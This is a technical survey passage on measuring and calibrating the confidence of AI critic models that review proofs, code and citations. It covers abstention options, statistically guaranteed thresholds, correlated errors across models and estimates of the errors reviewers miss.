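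A developer can get a measure of doubt from a critic in several ways:

| Signal | How the developer gets it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The critic writes a figure such as "80% sure" | Often much too high |
| Token probability | The developer reads the probability that the model gave to the word "pass" | Requires access to the model's internal probabilities |
| Disagreement between runs | The critic reviews the same step several times | Costs several times as much and misses mistakes that every run repeats |
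| Explicit third verdict | The critic can answer "cannot verify" | The critic's threshold for using it is unknown |

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these signals are not interchangeable. A model may have well-calibrated token probabilities but badly calibrated statements, or the reverse.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence was uninformative for all seven frontier models tested, and that token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better.

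Token probabilities are not reliably calibrated either, at least when the model predicts human preferences. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested GPT-4 on choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Its token probabilities and its stated confidence both had a calibration error of about 0.22.

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, compared stated confidence with agreement among ten runs. They also tried a probe, a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activity that predicts whether the verdict is right. The judges had to pick the better of two responses. The table shows their calibration errors on a harder test, PPE Correctness, and an easier one, RewardBench:

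| Judge | Test | Stated confidence | Agreement of ten runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Harder | 0.174 | 0.154 | 0.075 |
| Llama 70B | Harder | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| Qwen 32B | Harder | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Llama 8B | Easier | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.145 |
| Llama 70B | Easier | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | Easier | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

A model that always reports near-certainty looks well calibrated on an easy test, because its answers are nearly always right. The probes' confidence was too low on the easy test. They had an advantage on the harder test because the researchers had trained them on data from the same collection, but they also did better than the other methods on a second hard test that was not in their training data.

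Repeating the review does not reliably solve the problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three signals of correctness from GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement between runs correlated most strongly with correctness, but selecting answers by stated confidence left fewer errors, and the sample was too small to show which was better. On competition mathematics, where the model was almost always wrong, every signal was weak. The model gave a usable confidence figure on only 3 of 50 problems, and those figures averaged 92%.

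Training can improve a model's calibration, though the error remains higher on unfamiliar material. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured confidence by combining the confidence levels models stated with the agreement between their runs. Fine-tuning for calibration reduced the calibration error from 0.18 to 0.10 on questions like those in training, and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other kinds. After training, the models were about as badly calibrated on unfamiliar questions as they had been on familiar ones before it.

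### Giving the critic a third option

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested whether current models decline to pick an answer when given that option. Each question showed a passage from a US court opinion that cites an earlier case, and the model had to choose which of five holdings (legal conclusions) the court had cited that case for. Demir added the option "none of these" and replaced the correct holding with a wrong one in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions.

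Six language models, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of these cases. They ran with little or no reasoning and might do better with more. "None of these" is a definite answer and not quite an admission of doubt, but a critic that picks the nearest available answer is likely to have trouble giving either.

Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. When no correct holding was available, the most cautious of them, Jev, chose a wrong one in only 30% of cases. But it also answered "none of these" in 26% of the cases that had a correct holding, while every language model did so in fewer than 8%. A developer who offers a third option therefore has to accept whatever threshold the model uses for choosing it.

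The decision models' probabilities are useful because the developer can choose the threshold. Between a random question with a correct holding and a random question without one, the decision models gave "none of these" a higher probability on the latter 73% to 89% of the time. Accepting the best language model's answer only when a decision model agreed halved the language model's wrong citations.

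A critic can give both a verdict and a probability. The fact-checking agent in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) answers "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain" and adds a confidence score. The agent decides whether the evidence is sufficient, but a developer could use the score to overrule that decision.

### Setting a threshold with expert reviews

A critic's confidence can be useful even if it is badly calibrated. If its 95% verdicts are right only 80% of the time, a developer can discover this by comparing them with expert reviews, and set the threshold accordingly. Jung and colleagues turned this idea into a method with a statistical guarantee. The developer chooses the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, *α*, and the acceptable chance *δ* that the method fails to keep to it. It then works as follows:

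1. People label a calibration set of about 500 cases, and the AI judge gives a verdict and a confidence score on each.
2. The developer starts with a very high confidence threshold and counts how often the judge disagrees with people above it.
3. From this count, the developer calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, which holds with probability 1 − *δ*.
4. The developer lowers the threshold step by step, and stops before the bound exceeds *α*.

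Suppose *α* and *δ* are both 10%. At a threshold of 0.9, the judge gives 200 verdicts and 12 are wrong. The observed error rate is 6% and the upper bound is about 8.8%, so the threshold is acceptable. At 0.8, it gives 300 verdicts and 27 are wrong. The observed error rate of 9% is below the 10% limit, but the upper bound is about 11.5%, so the developer keeps the threshold at 0.9.

To show with 90% confidence that fewer than 2% of a critic's passes are flawed, experts have to check at least 114 passes and find no flaws. For a limit of 1%, they have to check at least 230. Checking 230 takes about a day if each item is a proof step and an expert can check 200 steps a day, but it takes most of a year if each item is a whole proof.

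Jung and colleagues combined the method with a cascade, a series of increasingly strong and expensive judges. A case goes to the next judge only if the previous one is not confident enough, and the last judge can also abstain. The judges were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, they chose the better of two summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people. The researchers repeated it with 1,000 random choices of calibration set:

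| Method | Coverage | How often it met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, trusting its own confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold set without the upper bound | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade, threshold set with the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The upper bound reduced coverage very little and nearly doubled the success rate. The cascade used GPT-4 for fewer than half of its verdicts. On a set of chatbot conversations with a target of 85% agreement with people, it covered 63.2% of cases and used GPT-4 for 17.5% of its verdicts. GPT-4 alone agreed with people on about 78% of all cases. The cases on which the cascade abstained were also harder for people, who agreed with each other 81.5% of the time on those and 90.2% of the time on the rest.

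A better confidence score increases coverage without weakening the guarantee. The team prompted each judge several times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaged the probabilities. This reduced GPT-4's calibration error on chatbot answers from 0.217 to 0.095. Examples with random labels still reduced it to 0.113, so most of the improvement came from varying the prompt rather than from imitating particular people. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) instead trained a model to estimate confidence, and met the targets more often with the same kind of cascade. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends such guarantees to choices among more than two options.

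*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) studies a task closer to a critic's, in which a judge model decides whether an answer to a factual question is right. If its token probabilities indicate too much uncertainty, it searches the web and judges again, and it abstains if the uncertainty is still too high. On one set of questions, with at most 20% of verdicts allowed to be wrong, searching raised the share of answers a small judge ruled on from 7% to 82%. In 14% to 29% of cases, however, the search results made the judge less certain.

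Coverage fell sharply when the researchers allowed fewer errors or used a stronger generator. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, one of the better judges:

| Generator | Questions | Coverage with 10% errors allowed | Coverage with 20% errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 78% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 26% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | TriviaQA | 46% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | HotpotQA | 7% | 53% |

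With a 5% limit, no judge covered more than 21% of any question set. Stronger judges would do better, but a 5% limit is still far too loose for a proof in which every step matters.

The proof of this guarantee applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main method searches many pairs for the one with the highest coverage. Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for the search. In their main tests, the error rate stayed within the limit even without this correction.

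### Guaranteeing that flags catch errors

A guarantee of agreement with experts can be worthless when errors are rare. If 95% of proof steps are sound, a critic that passes every step meets a 90% agreement target with full coverage but catches no errors. The developer needs a guarantee that specifically limits missed errors.

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to signal possible citation errors in AI-written literature reviews. A small model scores how likely each cited passage is to support its claim, and the system flags every citation that scores at or below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold by conformal prediction, which needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

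The system flags a citation if its score is no higher than a threshold. To set the threshold, take *n* citations that humans labeled unsupported and sort their scores from lowest to highest. To catch a share 1 − *α* of unsupported citations, the threshold should be the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. With 99 such citations and a target of 90%, this is the 90th score. If a new unsupported citation comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions, so the system has a 90% chance of flagging it.

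On held-out data, catch rates matched their targets of 90%, 94% and 98%. With only 25 calibration examples and a target of 90%, the rule caught 92%, while simply taking the 90th percentile caught 85%. At the 90% target, the system flagged about 3% of citations from OpenScholar and 6% from PaperQA2, both literature-review systems.

A developer could calibrate a proof critic in the same way, using steps that experts found flawed. Only the flawed steps count toward *n*, so if 5% of steps are flawed, expert reviews of 2,000 randomly chosen steps provide about 100 calibration examples.

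### Limits of these guarantees

The guarantees apply to averages, not to individual outputs. Suppose 90% of a critic's passes are on routine algebra, of which 1% are flawed, and the other 10% are on steps that apply theorems from elsewhere, of which 40% are flawed. The overall error rate is 4.9%, which meets a limit of 5%, but a pass on a theorem application is little evidence that the step is correct. The decision rule at the start of this section needs the error probability of the individual step. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of step brings the guarantee closer to that probability, but each threshold needs its own set of expert reviews.

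Conformal guarantees also average over the choice of calibration set, so an unlucky set can give a catch rate below the target. Jung and colleagues' method caps the chance of this at a chosen level, such as 10%.

The guarantees also assume that future cases resemble the calibration set, though moderate differences may do little harm. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on answers from some chatbots and tested them on answers from others, and still met their targets more than 90% of the time. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later, when many of the results had changed, and the error rate stayed within the limit.

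Goo and colleagues found that the difficulty of the calibration examples does matter. For calibration, they made unsupported citations by pairing a claim with an unrelated passage from the same paper, which the small model could easily detect. Real bad citations often point to a passage on the right topic that does not support the specific claim. A threshold chosen to catch 90% of the easy cases caught only 37% of a harder set, and one chosen to catch 98% caught 61%. Recalibrating on harder examples restores the guarantee, but more citations then need review. Planted errors could mislead the developer of a proof critic in the same way if they are easier to spot than the generator's own errors. The critic may also confidently pass an entirely new type of error.

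A critic can also agree with human labels and still be wrong. If an expert and a critic both overlook the same missing case, their verdicts count as agreement in the calibration data. The labels may also cover a narrower question than the user's. For example, Goo and colleagues' model checks whether a passage supports a claim, and its scores were almost unrelated to whether medical studies had reached a positive or negative conclusion.

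### Training a critic to rank its verdicts

When a developer sets thresholds using expert reviews, the critic only needs to give right verdicts higher confidence than wrong ones. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, argue that this is a different skill from calibration. A critic that gives every pass 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated if 95% of its passes are right, but its confidence cannot help anyone choose which passes to check.

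They measure ranking by sorting answers from highest to lowest confidence, calculating the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and averaging these rates. Suppose one of four answers is wrong. If it has the lowest confidence, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which average 0.06. If it has the highest confidence, the rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.52.

Their training method, RLSR, turns this measure into a reward. The higher an answer's confidence ranks in its batch, the more it gains if right or loses if wrong. In a batch of four, the gain or loss is 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 or 2.08, from least to most confident, so a mistake made with the most confidence loses about eight times as much as one made with the least.

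They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions that require combining several facts, and compared RLSR with RLCR, the method based on the Brier score, and with a reward for correct answers alone:

| Reward | Average error rate over all coverage levels | Accuracy on the most confident 10% | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.56 |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 53.5% | 0.05 |
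| RLSR | 0.44 | 66.0% | 0.24 |

RLCR produced the best-calibrated model, and RLSR produced the model that was best at choosing which answers to give. RLSR's numbers are not reliable probabilities, so a developer should not put them directly into the cost formula. But the developer can use expert reviews to measure how often the model is right at each level.

The team then tested the models on medical exam questions, which they answered correctly 57% to 59% of the time, and set thresholds for a target accuracy of 75%. On the test set, RLSR was 78.9% accurate at 3.0% coverage, and RLCR was 72.2% accurate at 1.4% coverage. They covered only about 38 and 18 questions, respectively, so the difference in accuracy could easily be luck. Training on rankings cannot make up for a model's lack of knowledge, and even with RLSR, an expert would still have had to answer 97% of the questions.

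These models answered questions rather than reviewing other models' work. The same reward could train a critic, since expert reviews show which of its verdicts are right, but each batch would need enough reviews to compare many verdicts.

### Questioning the generator before deciding

A critic that is unsure about a step can also ask the generator to justify it. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) describe a version of this called "prover-verifier deliberation". The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five claims that can be checked separately. The verifier can then accept the argument, reject it, or challenge its weakest claim. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer, and the verifier decides again. If the verifier has neither accepted nor rejected the argument after 12 turns, the attempt counts as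 a rejection.

An answer counts as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. Other answers could go to a stronger model or a person. Neither the prover nor the verifier is specially trained for its role.

The researchers tested this on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, and on 513 questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). For comparison, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer the GPQA questions eight times and accepted only unanimous answers:

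| Test | Method | Answers accepted | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Sonnet 4.6, checked by Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPQA | The same, with at least one challenge | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, checked by GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA | Sonnet 4.6, eight unanimous runs | 72% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| HLE | GPT-5.5, checked by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
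| HLE | Sonnet 4.6, checked by Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |

With Sonnet 4.6, accepting an answer only when all eight runs agreed was more accurate than deliberation with a compulsory challenge, and covered more questions. Deliberation used fewer model calls, about three to six per question instead of eight. It also caught different mistakes, rejecting 8 of the 12 wrong answers on which all eight runs agreed. Both methods accepted the answer on 54% of questions, and 96.3% of those answers were correct.

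On HLE, the answers Haiku accepted were less accurate than the others. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that it challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate. A critic that behaves this way will flag the steps it understands best and pass the ones it should escalate. Asking for a third verdict does not prevent this, so the developer has to compare the critic's verdicts with expert reviews in each subject.

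### Errors a critic can detect but not explain

A critic may have good reason to think an output is wrong without being able to identify the fault. Saunders and colleagues studied this in 2022 with language models trained to write short summaries and to criticize them. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. When the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries, reviewers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without.

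The models could also give a probability that a summary contained any flaw. To compare this ability with critique writing, the researchers used two methods to choose the better of two sampled summaries. They either picked the one to which the model gave a lower probability of being flawed, or had the model critique both and picked the one with the less severe valid flaw, as judged by a person. The probabilities led to better choices than the critiques, which suggests that the model could detect some flaws that it did not put into words. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the gap between the two methods showed no clear trend with model size.

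The gap also appeared on a logic puzzle, but on addition and a reading-comprehension test the critiques did better than the probabilities. A gap does not prove that the model had found a specific fault, because, as Saunders and colleagues note, it might have recognized the writing style of a person whose summaries were often poor.

If the critic cannot say what is wrong with a step, it should raise a flag even if *q* is above the upper threshold. The threshold rule assumes that reporting an error makes a review unnecessary, but in this case someone still has to search the whole step. The flag should include the probability of an error, so that experts can review a step that is 90% likely to be flawed before one that is 5% likely to be.

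## What it shows when a critic finds no error

Experts usually don't check an output that a critic has passed. How much a reader can trust a pass depends on how common flaws are among the outputs, what share of them the critic catches, and how often it rejects sound work.

### How far a pass lowers the risk

Suppose that 10% of a generator's outputs are flawed, and that a critic has 80% recall and raises false alarms on 5% of sound outputs. For 1,000 outputs, this gives:

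| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error found | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Pass | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 875 outputs that pass, 20 (about 2.3%) are flawed. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the general formula for this share, *π* × (1 − *R*)/(1 − *b*), where *π* is the share of all outputs that are flawed, *R* is recall and *b* is the share that the critic rejects. Here the formula gives 0.1 × 0.2/0.875.

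The chance that an output is flawed after a critic passes it depends on how often the generator produces flawed outputs. With the same critic, about 0.2% of passed outputs are flawed if 1% of all outputs are, but about 17% are flawed if half of all outputs are. A reader who knows only the critic's recall therefore can't tell how likely a passed output is to be flawed.

If the critic can also flag outputs it cannot verify, those outputs don't count as passes. The relevant error rate is then the share of flawed outputs that it passes, which may be much lower than the share it fails to report. In the first example of a 200-step proof, the critic reported 6 of the 10 errors and flagged 3 of the others, so only 1 of its 172 passes was wrong.

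Small risks add up over a long output. In the earlier example, 0.5% of steps are flawed, so 63% of 200-step proofs contain a flaw. If a critic with 80% recall and no false alarms passes every step of such a proof, there is still about an 18% chance that the proof contains one.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a reviewer of 90 AI-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels classed 55 as wrong. At its high effort setting, the model accepted 25 of the 55 wrong changes and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. If one in six incoming changes is wrong, roughly the rate for such Django changes, 91.2% of the changes it accepts are correct, compared with 83.3% without a reviewer. The 91.2% figure may be too low, because for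 32 of the wrong changes the original request may not have required what the stricter test checks.

A pass also doesn't show how thoroughly the critic checked. At the low effort setting, Opus 5.5 skipped its reasoning stage on 18 of the 90 changes. It passed all 18, and 6 of them were wrong.

A detailed confirmation can be just as misleading. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers swapped rows and columns in a table of data taken from research papers, then asked a model to check it. The model confirmed all 40 wrong entries as correct and cited page numbers for them.

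### Why repeated runs help less than they seem to

A developer can run the critic several times and reject an output if any run reports an error. If each run had an independent 80% chance of catching each flaw, three runs together would miss only 0.8% of flaws. But runs of the same model tend to miss the same flaws. Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5 review 20 of the changes again at high effort, and every verdict stayed the same. With so few repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as 16%.

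Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, works out what happens when a group of critics shares a blind spot. After *m* runs, the share of all outputs that are flawed and still get through is

*α* × [*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)^*m*],

where *α* is the share of outputs that are flawed, *c* is the share of flaws in the blind spot, and *s* is the chance that one run catches a flaw outside it. The formula assumes that runs are independent outside the blind spot and that someone fixes or rejects every flawed output that the critic reports.

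Suppose again that 10% of outputs are flawed and that a single run catches 80% of flaws, but that a tenth of the flaws are in a blind spot. A run must then catch about 89% of the others. The table shows what share of passes would be flawed:

| Runs | No blind spot, no false alarms | Blind spot, no false alarms | Blind spot, 5% false alarms per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.17% | 2.17% | 2.29% |
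| 2 | 0.44% | 1.22% | 1.35% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 1.11% | 1.29% |
| 8 | Below 0.0001% | 1.10% | 1.65% |

Of every 1,000 outputs, 900 are sound and 10 have a flaw that the critic always misses. If the critic raises no false alarms, all 910 pass, so at least 10 in 910 passing outputs (about 1.1%) are flawed. Running 64 checks per proof, as DeepSeekMath-V2 can, would not lower that minimum.

If false alarms are independent between runs, the critic keeps rejecting sound outputs after the third run but catches hardly any more flawed ones, so flawed outputs make up a growing share of what passes. By the eighth run, it has rejected about a third of the sound outputs.

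Gutiérrez's theorem assumes a blind spot and does not estimate how large real ones are. It implies that a developer who has reached the floor needs something the existing critics lack, such as new evidence, a formal proof checker, a human expert or a model with independent training data.

### Whether a different model helps

A second model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept a false claim as

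*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their error rates on false claims and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If the models accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of them. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5%, five times as many.

One study tested pairs of 15 open models on five sets of true and false statements, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36). But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs (8.9% compared with 9.8%), and with another type of classifier it was slightly higher (8.9% compared with 8.4%). The models' individual accuracy mattered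 more than whether they were related.

Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A panel of *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ* carries about as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent judges. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99%. Some of these shared mistakes may be reasonable readings, because the answer counted as right was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed.

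Studies of other tasks have also found strongly correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to agree if they are more accurate. Better critics may therefore be more likely to make the same mistakes as each other, even if they make fewer overall.

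A panel can still be useful if the developer does more than count votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, though perhaps sometimes by luck. With critics, a majority vote would discard a correct objection that only one of them raised. The developer can instead have an expert check every objection, though this means more false alarms.

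### Measuring recall when the true errors are unknown

All these calculations need the critic's recall, but nobody can directly count the errors that everyone has missed.

The most direct approach is to have experts check a random sample of the outputs that passed. In the example with 1,000 outputs, suppose experts check 200 of the 875 passes and find 5 flawed. That suggests about 22 flawed passes in all, so with 80 errors reported, recall is about 78%. Because this estimate is based on only 5 flawed outputs, the 95% interval for recall is wide, from roughly 61% to 92%. Evaluating a better critic requires an even larger sample, because fewer of its passes are flawed.

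Developers can also plant errors, as OpenAI did for CriticGPT, and count exactly how many the critic finds, but planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) compared five models on 100 code changes with automatically planted bugs and 50 real changes. It used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect critic. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.847 on the changes with planted bugs and 0.066 on the real changes.

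That drop exaggerates the difference between seeded and natural errors. The changes with seeded bugs had a median length of 5 lines, compared with 117 for those with natural bugs, and longer changes are harder to review. The researchers also treated the lines that a later fix removed or altered as the location of the bug, although some of those edits only changed the formatting. A fairer test would seed outputs of normal length with copies of mistakes the generator had made before.

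Another option is to use a set of outputs in which experts have already marked the errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, provide five such datasets, covering medicine, science, mathematics, programming, and a mixture of law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They contain long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or annotated with specific errors. The researchers tested whether models could tell sound solutions from flawed ones, and whether they could identify the error that the expert had marked. These are the best scores by any model on four of the tasks:

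| Task | Telling sound from flawed (F1) | Identifying the marked error |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 80% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% |
| Applying mathematical theorems | 0.87 | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 77% |

If a developer counts every rejection of a flawed solution as a correctly identified error, the critic will seem better at finding errors than it is. The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for a wrong reason. The best model identified the problem in only 40% of these, and human experts in 26%.

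Expert-marked sets also have limits. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that some of the flaws in their set are artificial and may differ from those a deceptive model would produce. Experts may disagree about which error comes first. They also miss errors, so a critic's score on such a set measures its recall only on the errors that experts noticed.

Errors found later can partly fill this gap. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) traced 1,000 confirmed bugs in public software back to the changes that introduced them. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change became part of the software, and people found the other half afterwards. In its top five comments, Claude Opus 5 mentioned 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, so the missed bugs were harder for the model too. The same test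 found up to a quarter fewer bugs in one large company's private code, where reviewers more often need to know the project.

Gorbett and colleagues check for errors without an expert by showing a model a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models both accept both statements in the same 6 of 100 pairs, then both models accepted at least 6% of the false statements. The true figure may be much higher, since this check misses cases where a model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

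### Estimating unseen errors from two reviewers

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between the errors that different reviewers find to estimate how many errors remain. Ecologists use it to count animals, and software engineers have applied it to code inspections since work by Eick and colleagues, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026).

Suppose that one reviewer finds 20 errors in a proof, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 10 of the first one's 20, which suggests that she finds about half of all errors. Her 15 errors should then be about half of the total, so the total is about 30:

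*N* ≈ 20 × 15/10 = 30.

Together the two reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so about 5 of the estimated 30 remain unseen. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of errors that each reviewer found, and *m* is the number that both found, a common correction for small samples estimates the total as (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, which is 29.5 here.

The estimate assumes that the two reviewers find errors independently, meaning that one is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other found it. If both notice the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, they will have more errors in common, and the estimate will be too low. With 12 errors in common instead of 10, the estimated total falls to 25. They have found 23 different errors, so only 2 seem to remain, although the larger overlap may just mean that they notice the same kinds of errors. Reviewers with different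 specialties can make the estimate too high. If one concentrates on algebra and the other on geometry, and they have only 5 errors in common, the estimate rises to 60.

Errors that neither reviewer could ever find don't affect the overlap between their lists. If the proof contains 15 such errors on top of 30 others, the estimate is still 30, but the true total is 45.

Yang and colleagues' results show how much this could matter when one reviewer is a person and the other a model. Of every 100 bugs in their collection, people caught 50 during review and Opus 5 caught about 72, with about 40 in common. Capture-recapture would estimate the total at about 90. People and the model together found 82, so the estimate would imply that they missed about 8, when they actually missed 18. The 18 excludes any bugs that nobody has found yet.

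False alarms distort the estimate as well. If the second reviewer also lists 5 errors that aren't real, the first reviewer is unlikely to list them too, and the estimate rises from 30 to 20 × 20/10 = 40. So someone has to check that each reported error is real before comparing the lists.

*Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for a usable capture-recapture estimate at four inspectors. Four runs of one critic are no substitute, because they are likely to miss mostly the same errors. A small overlap between the runs' lists of confirmed errors suggests that many errors remain, but a large overlap is weak evidence that few do.

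### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI's code reviewer, which Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025, deliberately gives up some recall. In the earlier example of its rule for comments, a finding needed about a 21% chance of being correct, so the reviewer would not report the same bug at an estimated 15% chance. When it leaves no comment, this means only that it found nothing worth an engineer's time, not that the code is probably sound.

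The difference can be large. Suppose 10% of outputs are flawed and a developer can choose between three invented critics:

| Critic | Recall | False alarms on sound outputs | Precision | Share of passes that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision first | 40% | 1% | 82% | 6.3% |
| Balanced | 80% | 5% | 64% | 2.3% |
| Recall first | 95% | 30% | 26% | 0.8% |

The precision-first critic writes the most reliable comments, but the outputs it passes are about eight times as likely to be flawed as those the recall-first critic passes.

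Trębacz and colleagues make a similar distinction between the reviewer that engineers use and the automated checks that OpenAI uses when training models to write code. The training checks are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, and false alarms matter less. Instructions can also make the same model report only the most certain and critical problems, or as many findings as it can. A developer could therefore show engineers the comments from a strict setting and use a more sensitive setting to decide whether an output passes.

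Another test measured how the reviewer's recall depends on its computing budget, using serious problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The reviewer still found a large share of these problems with a small fraction of the tokens (pieces of text) that the generator had used. A larger budget mainly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. At every budget, it found more of the known problems in human-written code than in model-written code, and cutting the budget lowered recall more on model-written code.

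By October 2025, the reviewer was handling over 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI, and every change in the company's own repositories. More than 80% of users' reactions to its comments were positive. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Authors altered the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes.

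Most of these figures describe the reviewer's comments, not how many bugs were in the 64% of Codex changes that received none. Trębacz and colleagues do report that fewer changes now need bug fixes afterwards, which is better evidence about missed errors, but they don't say how many fewer. Codex and its reviewer also use the same underlying model, so they may overlook the same bugs. The team monitors this by comparing how often the reviewer raises useful issues in human and Codex code. It has found the reviewer similarly effective on both, but this comparison can't detect a type of bug that the model both writes and overlooks.

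Later studies of other reviewers confirm that a reviewer can make useful comments and still miss most defects. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems on 174 code changes, each with a known defect. The best system found about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. If 10% of changes were flawed and a reviewer caught only 8.1% of those, a change it didn't flag would still have about a 9.3% chance of being flawed.

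Yang and colleagues' results are much better, probably in part because they used newer models that could explore the whole codebase. Between February and July 2026, the best model's average recall in its top five comments rose from 47.7% to 71.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found 65.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 49.0% of those they had missed. The model was tested in a general-purpose coding tool, so OpenAI's own reviewer may do better or worse. More computation also raised recall, from 36% at low effort to 57% at maximum effort for a smaller OpenAI model, at 23 times the cost.

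### Over-reliance on a clean review

A clean review can make people less careful. Suppose an expert reading normally catches 70% of errors, but catches only 20% when she skims an output that the critic has passed. If the critic and the expert miss errors independently, the share that both miss is:

| Critic's recall | Expert reads normally | Expert skims after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 30% | – |
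| 80% | 6% | 16% |
| 40% | 18% | 48% |

With these numbers, a critic with 80% recall is still worth having if the expert skims, but one with 40% recall results in more missed errors than if the expert had worked alone. People who learn that a precision-first reviewer's comments are usually right may wrongly assume that it is just as reliable when it flags nothing.

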